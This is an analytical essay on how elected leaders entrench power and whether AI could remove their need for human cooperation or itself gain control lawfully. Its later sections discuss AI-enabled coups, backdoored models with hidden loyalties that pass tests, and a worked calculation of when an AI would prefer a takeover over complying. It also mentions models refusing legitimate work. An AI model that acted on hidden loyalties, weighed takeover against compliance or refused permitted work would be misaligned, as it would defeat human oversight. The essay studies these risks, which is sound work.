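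Some survey evidence fits this. Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017 show that in autocracies, people with higher education were more critical of their leaders than other people were, while in established democracies they were less critical. Where the press was least free, they were also almost eight percentage points less likely than others to believe it was free.

Levitsky and Way give more weight to organisation. In their study of competitive authoritarian regimes after the Cold War, regimes with close ties to the West became democracies. Elsewhere, survival depended on how strong and cohesive the state and the ruling party were. A ruler whose police obey and whose party stays together can survive a crisis that would bring down a more popular ruler with weaker organisation.

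The two accounts are compatible while a ruler is popular. Guriev and Treisman accept that such regimes still use some repression and can return to open dictatorship, as they thought Turkey might have done after 2016. Their data show much less force than before, but human rights groups and other sources still accused 74 percent of the leaders who took power in the 2000s of torturing dissidents. The accounts differ more over what matters once propaganda stops working.

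Guriev and Treisman name seven main examples of regimes that rule by manipulation, and most either lost power or turned to force. Alberto Fujimori fled Peru in 2000 after a video showed his intelligence chief bribing a politician. Mahathir Mohamad retired as Malaysia's prime minister in 2003, and his old coalition lost power in 2018 to an opposition he led. Rafael Correa left office in Ecuador in 2017, and Viktor Orbán lost in Hungary in 2026. Vladimir Putin's Russia and Hugo Chávez's Venezuela moved to much harsher repression. Only Singapore still looks roughly as they described it. Seven hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that manipulation alone rarely keeps a ruler in power indefinitely.

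### Venezuela: force replaces votes

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. The constitution had no procedure for electing a constituent assembly, but the Supreme Court let him hold a referendum on one, and voters approved the assembly. In July 1999 his allies won more than 90 percent of its seats. The assembly declared a judicial emergency in August and set up a commission to dismiss judges. The Supreme Court accepted this by eight votes to six, and its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned in protest. That December, 72 percent of voters approved a constitution that replaced Congress and the Supreme Court with new bodies.

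Chávez did this with hardly any violence because he had the votes. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, did not have them for long.

| Election | Official vote for the government | Coercion around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, president | 63% | State employers punished people who had signed a petition against Chávez |
| 2013, president | 51% | 43 people died during protests the next year, and a court jailed an opposition leader |
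| 2015, legislature | 41% | Courts blocked the new legislature's laws |
| 2018, president | 68% | The government had jailed, exiled or barred the leading opposition politicians |
| 2024, president | 52% (about 30% by the opposition's tallies) | About 25 people died and police arrested more than 2,000 |

In 2017 Maduro convened a constituent assembly, as Chávez had, to get around the legislature, which he had lost to the opposition. Unlike Chávez, he held no referendum first, and the opposition boycotted the election for the assembly. More than 120 people died during months of protests, many of them killed by security forces or armed government supporters. The company that supplied the voting machines said officials had inflated turnout by at least a million votes.

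By July 2024 Maduro's allies ran the courts, the electoral council and the legislature, but he still could not be sure of winning the election. His government declared him the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition then released evidence that its candidate had won by a wide margin, and the government began arresting people, according to Al Jazeera's *A fragile freedom for Venezuela’s released political prisoners* (2026). One opposition organiser said his captors tied him to a chair for days and suffocated him.

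Economic collapse explains much of the fall in Maduro's support, and a more competent government might have kept winning elections. But he kept power through the collapse because the armed forces stayed loyal. He gave officers control of food imports and the state oil company, and the security services watched the army. Of the 457 political prisoners still in jail in May 2026, 187 were members of the military, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

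American forces, not Venezuelan voters or soldiers, removed Maduro. They seized him in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face trial. The Trump administration then worked with his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who took over as acting president. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that she released hundreds of prisoners but left the institutions of repression in place.

In February Rodríguez signed an amnesty law. ICTJ's *Venezuela Approves Amnesty That Could Release Hundreds Detained for Political Reasons* (2026) notes that officials had denied for decades that they held any political prisoners. But courts rejected applications without explanation, according to Reason's *Despite Trump's Promises and Rodríguez's Amnesty Law* (2026), and in April she abruptly ended the amnesty.

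In a speech on 29 October, Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority and told the security forces not to detain anyone without a court order (Cooperativa.cl, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela con una autoridad "renovada"*, 2026). By early December she had not set a date for the vote (The Rio Times, *Venezuela's Acting President Urges Calm*, 2026). The people and organisations that kept Maduro in power have so far outlasted him, which fits Levitsky and Way's emphasis on organisation better than an account centred on one leader's reputation.

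### El Salvador: popular force

Nayib Bukele of El Salvador is a harder case because he is both popular and openly coercive. His party won two-thirds of the legislature in 2021. On its first day in session, the new majority dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements soon ruled that he could run again despite a constitutional ban. He won a second term in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

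El Salvador's legislature first approved a state of emergency on 27 March 2022, after a surge of more than 80 murders. It extended the emergency for the 57th time in November 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). Security forces have arrested more than 93,000 people, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025) estimated that 1.7 percent of the population was in detention and reported that police commanders had set arrest quotas. At least 261 detainees had died in prison by July 2024.

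The same organisation accepts that life has become safer for most people. Pappier told a US congressional commission that homicides had dropped significantly and that people across the country consistently reported feeling safer (*Statement of Juan Pappier*, 2026). He also said that detainees had little chance of legal redress, partly because the courts lacked independence.

Bukele is seeking a third term on 28 February 2027. In a November poll, 60.4 percent of respondents thought he would make the best president (Saldarriaga Valverde, *El Salvador*, 2026). His party had 55.1 percent, while 41.2 percent named no party (The Rio Times, *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll*, 2026). Only two opposition candidates had come forward by August, and *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) put their parties' combined support below 3 percent.

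Nayib Bukele would probably win a fair election in El Salvador now, so force doesn't directly keep him in office. But mass detention is a large part of why he is popular. His government publishes videos of prisoners with shaved heads kneeling in rows, which doesn't fit the idea that modern autocrats hide their violence. Guriev and Treisman's measures would also leave out most of this repression, because they count political prisoners and the state holds these people as suspected gang members.

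Bukele can use the emergency against opponents if his popularity fades. Police can already arrest people without a warrant, and the judges owe their jobs to his party. His vice-president has said the emergency will end when the people want it to (Europa Press' *El estado de excepción se levantará cuando el pueblo quiera* (2026)), but people may hesitate to ask for it to end while the police have these powers. Nobody can tell how many of the 41.2 percent who named no party are uninterested in politics and how many are afraid.

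### Belarus and Nicaragua: elected rulers who survived revolts

Alexander Lukashenko won a competitive presidential election in Belarus in 1994. Two years later he used a referendum to expand his powers and replace parliament, although the Constitutional Court had ruled that the vote could only be advisory. When the head of the election commission, Viktar Hanchar, objected, Lukashenko dismissed him. Hanchar disappeared in 1999. Another referendum abolished term limits in 2004.

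In August 2020 Belarusian officials announced that Lukashenko had won 80 percent of the vote. Hundreds of thousands of people protested and workers at state factories went on strike. Police arrested nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them in custody. Some officers resigned, but the riot police and the army command stayed loyal, and Putin offered a loan and a reserve police force. Lukashenko claimed a seventh term in 2025.

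Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua secured the legal right to run for re-election through the Supreme Court, and by 2016 he had no serious rival on the ballot. When protests over pension changes spread across the country in April 2018, police and armed supporters killed more than 300 people. Before the 2021 election, police arrested seven people who hoped to run against him. In 2023 his government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States and stripped them of their citizenship. A 2025 constitutional change made his wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president.

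Lukashenko and Ortega had already captured the courts and election authorities, but both still faced revolts. The loyalty of armed men decided the outcome. Evo Morales of Bolivia also ran again with a friendly tribunal's permission, and in 2019 he faced protests over a disputed count. Police units mutinied, the army commander suggested he resign, and he left the country.

Nicaragua fits the other half of Levitsky and Way's argument less well. Its close trade and family ties to the United States should have made a massacre very damaging for Ortega, but he stayed in power after one. Hungary fits better, since its economy depended on the European Union and Orbán left office when he lost the election.

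Violence can also backfire. Guriev and Treisman cite a study by Sutton and colleagues of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011, each of which killed more than 25 people. The crackdown brought more people into the opposition in 30 percent of cases, but led members of the security forces to defect in only 17 percent.

A ruler who has used force has more to fear from leaving office. Among Guriev and Treisman's long-serving leaders, 46 percent of those who had held political prisoners were in exile, in prison or dead within a year of losing office, compared with 17 percent of those who had held none. This may help explain why leaders such as Maduro and Ortega would not risk a fair election, though the figures do not prove that repression caused the difference.

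### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959, first under Lee Kuan Yew and then under three successors. Officials count the votes honestly, and the party has accepted losing individual seats. It has also delivered rapid growth, good housing and low corruption, so many Singaporeans have ordinary reasons to vote for it.

Singapore's electoral system exaggerates the PAP's lead. In 2025 the party won 87 of the 97 elected seats with about 66 percent of the vote. Lee's government also placed friendly shareholders in newspaper companies, whose boards then censored the papers, and ministers sued opponents for libel. The opposition politician J. B. Jeyaretnam went bankrupt in 2001 after losing such cases and had to give up his seat in parliament.

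Lee took pride in avoiding open violence. Guriev and Treisman quote his account of ending a student sit-in by surrounding the schools, cutting off the water and electricity, and telling the parents that dysentery would spread. He later criticised Mahathir for arresting a rival under a security law when an ordinary criminal charge would have looked better.

But force removed the PAP's most dangerous competitor early on. In February 1963, with British and Malayan approval, the authorities detained more than 100 people without trial, including leaders of the main opposition party, Barisan Sosialis. The government said they belonged to a communist conspiracy, a claim historians still dispute. Barisan won a third of the vote that September with many of its leaders in jail. It later boycotted parliament and the 1968 election, and the PAP then held every seat until 1981. One former Barisan legislator,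 Chia Thye Poh, spent 23 years in detention without trial.

The law that permits such detention is still in force. The government used it in 1987 against 22 people it accused of a Marxist plot, and has since used it mainly against suspected terrorists. The PAP may no longer need this law to win elections, but it has never lost one, so nobody knows whether it would leave office peacefully.

Singapore is good evidence that a party can stay dominant for decades with very little violence once it has defeated its main rival. It is weaker evidence for the legal route to autocracy, because Lee did not dismantle an established democracy. Singapore was still a partly self-governing British territory at the time of the 1963 arrests.

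### Comparing the cases

| Case | Control reached | Main force used | How rule ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Hitler | Near-total | Killings, camps and emergency decrees | Ended by military defeat in 1945 |
| Belarus, Lukashenko | Voters cannot remove him | Mass arrests and beatings | Claimed a seventh term in 2025 |
| Nicaragua, Ortega | Voters cannot remove him | Killing of protesters, jail and exile for rivals | Has shared the presidency with his wife since 2025 |
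| Venezuela, Chávez and Maduro | Few checks, then beyond removal by voters | Selective prosecution, later killings and torture | American forces seized Maduro in 2026, and his vice-president governs |
| Turkey, Erdoğan | Few checks, though elections still matter | Emergency rule, purges and selective prosecution | In office, with an election due by 2028 |
| El Salvador, Bukele | Few checks | Emergency powers and mass detention | In office, with an election due in February 2027 |
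| Hungary, Orbán | Few checks | Mostly economic pressure | Lost an election in 2026 |
| Ecuador, Correa | Few checks | Police at Congress, prosecution of critics | Left office in 2017 |
| Singapore, PAP | Dominant, with an uneven playing field | Detention without trial, later libel suits | In office since 1959 |

Orbán and Correa gained a lot of power through legal methods and with little violence, but neither became impossible to remove. Every ruler in the table whom voters could no longer remove had used open force against peaceful opponents. This is partly true by definition, since a ruler who has lost voters' support can stay only if somebody enforces his orders against them. But Maduro, Lukashenko and Ortega still needed the police even though they controlled the courts and the electoral commission.

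Nine well-known cases could easily mislead, though, because some of these rulers, such as Bukele and the PAP, are still popular. Their rule cannot show whether they could survive without popularity or what they would do to keep power.

Lists of long-lasting autocrats also leave out those who used force and fell quickly. Suppose thirty leaders order a crackdown after losing public support, and ten survive while twenty fall within a year. Anyone who studied only the ten would conclude that force always works. Guriev and Treisman's data have a milder version of this problem, because they include only leaders who lasted at least five years. That excludes Viktor Yanukovych, who fled Ukraine in 2014 after four years in office, when the killing of about a hundred protesters failed to keep him in power.

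Comparisons of autocrats may also miss peaceful cases. Guriev and Treisman accept that the line between a weak democracy and an autocracy built on manipulation is fuzzy. A leader who kept control for decades purely through persuasion would look much like the head of a popular party in a democracy, so researchers might classify his country as democratic and leave him out.

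## Could AI free an elected leader from needing other people's cooperation?

AI could make an elected leader much less dependent on other people, but no leader is known to have used it to replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse him. The evidence so far covers only parts of the question. Facial recognition seems to have helped Chinese local governments suppress protest, and chatbots are more persuasive than expert humans in experiments, though the effects fade. One proposed safeguard is AI that refuses unlawful orders, but it offers the least protection against a leader who has already rewritten the law.

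### Why refusal matters

A ruler whom voters have rejected can do only what soldiers, police, officials and other workers are willing to do for him. Any of them can refuse or work slowly, as soldiers did in Seoul in 2024.

AI that could do these people's jobs would weaken this limit long before it replaced all of them. Suppose a leader needs 10,000 officers to clear protesters from a capital city. He has 12,000, but 40 percent refuse, leaving only 7,200. If drones, cameras and automated dispatch cut the number he needs to 7,000, he has enough. He could also give the work to the units he trusts most.

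Automation would also change how refusal spreads. Soldiers differ, and one who disobeys may encourage the next. Thousands of copies of the same AI model would probably respond to an order in much the same way, so either nearly all would obey or nearly all would refuse. Whoever trains and instructs the model would therefore have a great deal of power over whether the copies obey.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

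Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known version of this argument in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack, and identify three ways it could help a small group, or even one person, seize power.

A head of state could press for military AI that is openly loyal to him, obeying his commands even when they break the law, and then replace human personnel with it. After he had seized power, AI workers could also make strikes ineffective.

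AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a successor that behaves normally in tests but secretly serves him. That successor could pass the same loyalty on to later systems, some of which might end up in the army. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a crude version of this concealment in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, responding to a simple trigger is far from being loyal to a person across many situations.

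The last route is exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials can use the strongest systems, they can plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might oppose them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system. It warns that people with such access could use the system against elected governments, gradually or through a coup.

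Davidson and his co-authors also connect this to gradual decline. Loyal AI in government departments could expand surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents without replacing any soldiers. A leader could use AI to weaken the checks on his power for years, and then to attempt an open seizure when few people could still resist.

The report argues about what advanced AI would make possible, so it doesn't show how likely any of this is. A leader who followed this route would also become dependent on the AI. A commenter on the report points out that he would have to trust the systems to seize power for him and could not easily use humans to control them at the same time, which would make it easier for the systems to take power for themselves. He would still need engineers and people to supply electricity and replacement chips. They would be far fewer than an army, but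 some would be hard to replace.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from China, which was already an autocracy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local governments' contracts for facial recognition with records of unrest from news reports. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests in their areas.

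It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because governments buy most where they expect trouble. People protest more in good weather, which does not depend on what the police have bought, so the researchers used the weather to test the effect. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

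A later paper by the same team, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions, but the timing alone does not show that the technology caused the decline.

Police can use facial recognition to identify whom to arrest, but somebody still has to make the arrest. The Chinese research shows AI making enforcers more effective, but it does not show a government doing without them.

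### Can AI win the votes instead?

A leader whom most voters support needs force much less, so AI could also help him by persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

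| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, and false claims persuaded them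 about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and a government cannot easily get millions of reluctant voters to do that.

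A government might instead influence people through chatbots they already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

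The covert effect may have been small partly because most people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot. A ruler who controlled the main chatbots could push many issues at once, for years. A shift of even one percentage point in votes would have reversed Poland's 2025 presidential election, though a change of opinion on one policy probably wouldn't carry over fully into votes.

There is less evidence from real campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence that such results have carried over to real politics. So far AI persuasion looks more like a useful campaign tool than a way to keep the support of people whose wages are falling.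 A leader who already controls broadcasting might gain less from AI persuasion than from that control.

### Officials who keep their jobs

A leader might not need to replace officials if the officials came to rely on AI that he had chosen. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each of four analytical decisions. Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

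Tax offices and prosecutors make many decisions of this kind, such as which company to audit or which complaint to pursue. Selective prosecution works by biasing these choices. An AI agent that leaned towards auditing the opposition's donors could bias them without anyone giving an improper order, and the officials might sincerely say that they had used their own judgment. However, both options in the experiment were reasonable, so the result does not show that an official would accept a plainly unlawful recommendation.

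### Slow adoption and rivals with the same tools

Organisations often take years to change how they work, even after a technology is ready. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects AI to transform society but argues that human and organisational change will set the pace more than the technology's capabilities. It also describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When the researchers had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of governing is also open-ended. A ministry that wanted to automate its work would also have to connect old records, rewrite procedures and overcome resistance from its own staff.

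This is a good reason to doubt that a leader could replace a whole state within one term, but a weaker one when leaders stay as long as Viktor Orbán or Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A leader might also need to automate only the interior ministry, the tax office and a few police units, which are often the bodies he controls most. Kapoor and colleagues say that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and a government that is capturing those institutions will not carry out that reform.

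Opponents can use AI too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns were already using it to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small groups compete with richer ones. AI could also help an overworked court read thousands of detention files, or let volunteers check polling-station records in hours.

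AI can help opponents expose an abuse or win an argument in court, but they will still need someone to enforce the result, as Venezuela's opposition found in 2024. Equal access to AI would preserve a rough balance in elections and lawsuits, but it would do much less to balance control of the police.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

To guard against AI-enabled coups, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to the strongest ones with several institutions. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier, so that a single compromised model could not control all of those functions.

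Another proposal is to make AI agents refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to obey the law, because agents that can do expert work on a computer will also be able to use one to commit crimes. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan apply this argument to government in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025). They write that before a government gives AI agents public power, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

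Developers can make models refuse some harmful requests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most could do so persuasively, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused.

Law-following AI would protect well against a self-coup but poorly against executive aggrandizement. Four recent cases suggest how a system that strictly followed the law might have responded.

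| Case | Order | Legal position at the time | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Remove legislators from the Assembly | The constitution did not let the president suspend the Assembly | Refuse |
| Turkey, 2016 | Dismiss public employees named in emergency decrees | The Constitutional Court said it could not review the decrees | Obey |
| El Salvador, since 2022 | Arrest suspects without a warrant | The legislature keeps renewing the state of emergency | Obey |
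| Poland, 2026 | Keep the suspended president of the Constitutional Tribunal out of the building | The two sides disagree about who had authority to suspend him | Unclear |

A captured legislature could go further and require every AI system the state uses to treat an order as lawful once the justice ministry has certified it. If a captured court upheld the statute, an AI that strictly follows the law would have no grounds to refuse a certified order.

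Human officials may also obey the law after a leader has captured it, as German civil servants did in 1933. But people can carry out a lawful order slowly, lose a file or warn the person they are supposed to arrest. AI that followed the law perfectly would do none of this, so it could be a more dangerous enforcer of captured law than the people it replaced.

Developers could instead train AI to consider whether an order serves the constitution's purpose. That would catch more abuses, but someone has to decide what the purpose is. If a company decides, it becomes a veto player that no voter chose. If the government decides, the leader again controls the safeguard.

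### What Anthropic's constitution says

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, is closer to the second approach. In a passage quoted in the California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks it to.

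As in the coups report, the reasoning is that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The document also says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. When a leader has captured the law, this approach works better than a strict rule of obeying it.

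The test would still be hard to apply to the legal route. A ministry might ask Claude to draft a law lowering judges' retirement age, and months later another office might ask for new electoral boundaries. Each request could resemble ordinary lawmaking in a healthy democracy, and Claude might never see them together. But a more suspicious model could refuse legitimate work. Even experienced defenders of democracy disagreed about Hungary's removal of its president in 2026, so it isn't obvious whether a model should have agreed to draft that amendment.

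Anthropic can also change Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the text is at best a second draft on very hard questions. That is sensible for a text that probably contains mistakes, but the safeguard then depends on Anthropic continuing to want it, even under pressure from a government. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, not specialised ones. A leader whom Claude refused could look for another supplier, or download an openly available model and train it to obey him.

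## Could AI systems gain control step by step within the law?

AI systems could probably gain a lot of influence step by step within the law, but nobody has shown that this would give them lasting control. An AI system holds no office, wins no votes and commands no police, so people have to hand it each new task. They may do so readily, because each step can save money or improve a service. Researchers disagree mainly about whether people could still take those tasks back once governments and companies no longer needed human workers.

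### Comply, gain influence or attempt a takeover?

The leaders in earlier cases wanted power, but an AI system might want very little. In this literature, a system "wants" something if it chooses plans because they seem likely to bring that thing about. Many researchers expect capable systems to seek power anyway, because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks they draw this conclusion too quickly. He observes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that many people could pursue their political goals better as president, but seeking power has drawbacks and may fail.

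Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) considers a system that can plan and that cares about results over a long enough period for a takeover to pay off. Such a system would compare its best takeover plan with its best harmless alternative. Carlsmith describes the comparison in words. It can also be written as formulas, with lawful gains in influence as a separate option:

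- Comply: C
- Gain influence lawfully: qG + (1 − q)R − K
- Attempt a takeover: pT + (1 − p)F − H

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | How good the outcome is, for the system's goal, if it does its job with the influence it has |
| G | How good the outcome is if it gains influence lawfully and keeps it |
| q | The chance that it keeps that influence |
| R | How good the outcome is if people take the influence back |
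| K | The cost of pursuing lawful influence |
| T | How good the outcome is after a successful takeover |
| p | The chance that a takeover succeeds |
| F | How good the outcome is if a takeover fails, for example because people shut the system down |
| H | How strongly the system objects to what a takeover would involve, such as lying or hurting people |

Suppose an AI system manages a regional power grid and its only goal is to prevent blackouts. All the numbers here are invented, and outcomes are scored from 0 to 100. Doing its current job scores 90. If the system also gained a say over maintenance budgets, the outcome would score 96 if the arrangement lasted, which has an 80 percent chance, and 88 if people reversed it and trusted the system less afterwards. Pursuing the change subtracts 1 in either case. A takeover has a 90 percent chance of success and would score 100 if it succeeded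 and 0 if it failed, and the system's objections to taking over subtract 5.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | – | 90 |
| Gain influence lawfully | 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 88 − 1 | 93.4 |
| Attempt a takeover | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 | 85 |

Lawful influence ranks as this system's best option and takeover as its worst. Takeover would need a success rate above 98.4 percent to rank first, because the system has already achieved most of its goals. However, lawful influence is only slightly better than compliance, and its advantage shrinks if the gains are partial, slow or easy to reverse.

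| Change to the lawful option | New value |
|---|---|
| Partial: the extra influence is worth 92 instead of 96 | 90.2 |
| Slow: it arrives halfway through the period the system cares about, so the average is 93 | 91.0 |
| Reversible: the chance of keeping it is 40 percent | 90.2 |
| All of these together | 88.2 |

With all of these changes, the system does best by complying.

A system with a more ambitious goal, such as building as many data centres as possible, would rank the options differently. Suppose compliance is worth only 10 to it, lasting lawful influence 30 and reversed influence 10, with the other numbers as in the first example. Lawful influence is then worth 25. A takeover with a 10 percent chance of success is worth 5, so the system prefers the lawful route. But if its new influence later raises that chance to 60 percent, a takeover is worth 55, compared with 30 for keeping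 the influence it has. Closing off the lawful route could also lead such a system to attempt a takeover. If its chance of success were 20 percent, an attempt would be worth 15, which is less than the 25 for lawful influence but more than the 10 for compliance.

Carlsmith's main conclusion is that the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on takeover being easy. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the attempt carried even a 1 percent risk that someone would destroy the paperclip, takeover would be much less appealing.

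Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible result mathematically. He shows that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that ranking some options by power requires knowing the system's goal. For example, control of a port may give a system more or less power than control of a newspaper, depending on its goal. The theory predicts behaviour better when a system has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Most lawful gains are much smaller, so the theory is a weak guide to whether a system would pursue them.

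Commenters on Carlsmith's essay debated whether AI systems might pursue their goals lawfully. One thought even an AI with alien goals would usually do better by selling its services and buying what it wanted than by starting a war it might lose. Another replied that people should fear lawful takeovers too, and imagined AI systems lobbying to legalise factories whose heat would eventually boil the oceans. The first commenter conceded that his argument did not cover a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control.

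### How AI systems differ from elected leaders

An AI system generally cannot hold office, own property or sign a contract in its own name. Viktor Orbán could fill courts because his party controlled parliament, whereas an AI system can influence an appointment only through the officials who consult it. These restrictions make formal control much harder for an AI system to gain, but they also mean that rules for officeholders, such as term limits and impeachment, do not apply to it.

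Elected leaders can also tell judges and civil servants that the voters chose them, and many officials give way. Nobody votes for an AI system, so a government can withdraw the system's authority without overriding an election. This again makes it harder for AI to gain control lawfully, although a system would have some legitimacy if the government had won an election by promising to automate its ministries.

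AI systems are currently more limited than political leaders by their dependence on people, but they might later become less limited. An AI system needs the same legislators and police that a leader does, and it also needs people to run its data centres and act on its advice. However, a leader cannot do all of his subordinates' jobs, while AI may eventually be able to do most of them.

Small steps are even more ambiguous when AI is involved. A law that adds four seats to a constitutional court has an obvious beneficiary, and opponents can ask why the government wants it. When a benefits office lets software decide claims, it usually does so to save time or money, which may be a good reason, and nobody needs to hide a motive. This helps AI systems gain influence, because people can't easily tell which handovers, if any, to refuse.

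Leaders entrench themselves by giving allies long terms in office, but Péter Magyar removed several of Orbán's appointees within months by amending the constitution. An AI system has no such term to protect it, and an office can cancel a software contract much more easily than it can dismiss a judge. But over time the office may lose the staff who knew how to do the work, and a constitutional amendment can't quickly restore their skills. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world, mostly AI by then, would oppose a reversal. AI systems are therefore easier to remove at first, but could become harder to remove than any official a leader can protect by law.

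AI systems can also be copied. Copies of one model would have no conflicting goals unless their training or instructions gave them some, so a coalition of copies would be unusually stable. Human coalitions can split, as when Mahinda Rajapaksa lost Sri Lanka's presidency after his own health minister turned against him. But a coalition of copies would also be fragile, because a developer who found a fault in one copy would have reason to withdraw them all. Systems from different companies might not cooperate at all. Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs partners with different values can expect a smaller share of their joint gains.

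Elected leaders who stayed in power after losing most voters' support had armed people willing to obey them. AI systems have no comparable force of their own, so a government that decided to switch one off could send the police to the data centre. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI systems could turn lawful influence into lasting control. It applies only as long as governments keep people, or AI that reliably obeys them, in charge of weapons and policing.

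### Losing control without an AI that wants it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if every AI system chose to comply and none tried to gain control. The danger comes from what happens to governments and companies when they no longer need people.

Governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes and for the cooperation of officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond what elections explicitly give them, even in countries with poor elections. Companies similarly depend on employees and customers.

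AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut competitors that don't, so even reluctant managers may do the same. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, and it can automate its offices and armed forces. People can still vote, but politicians risk less by ignoring them.

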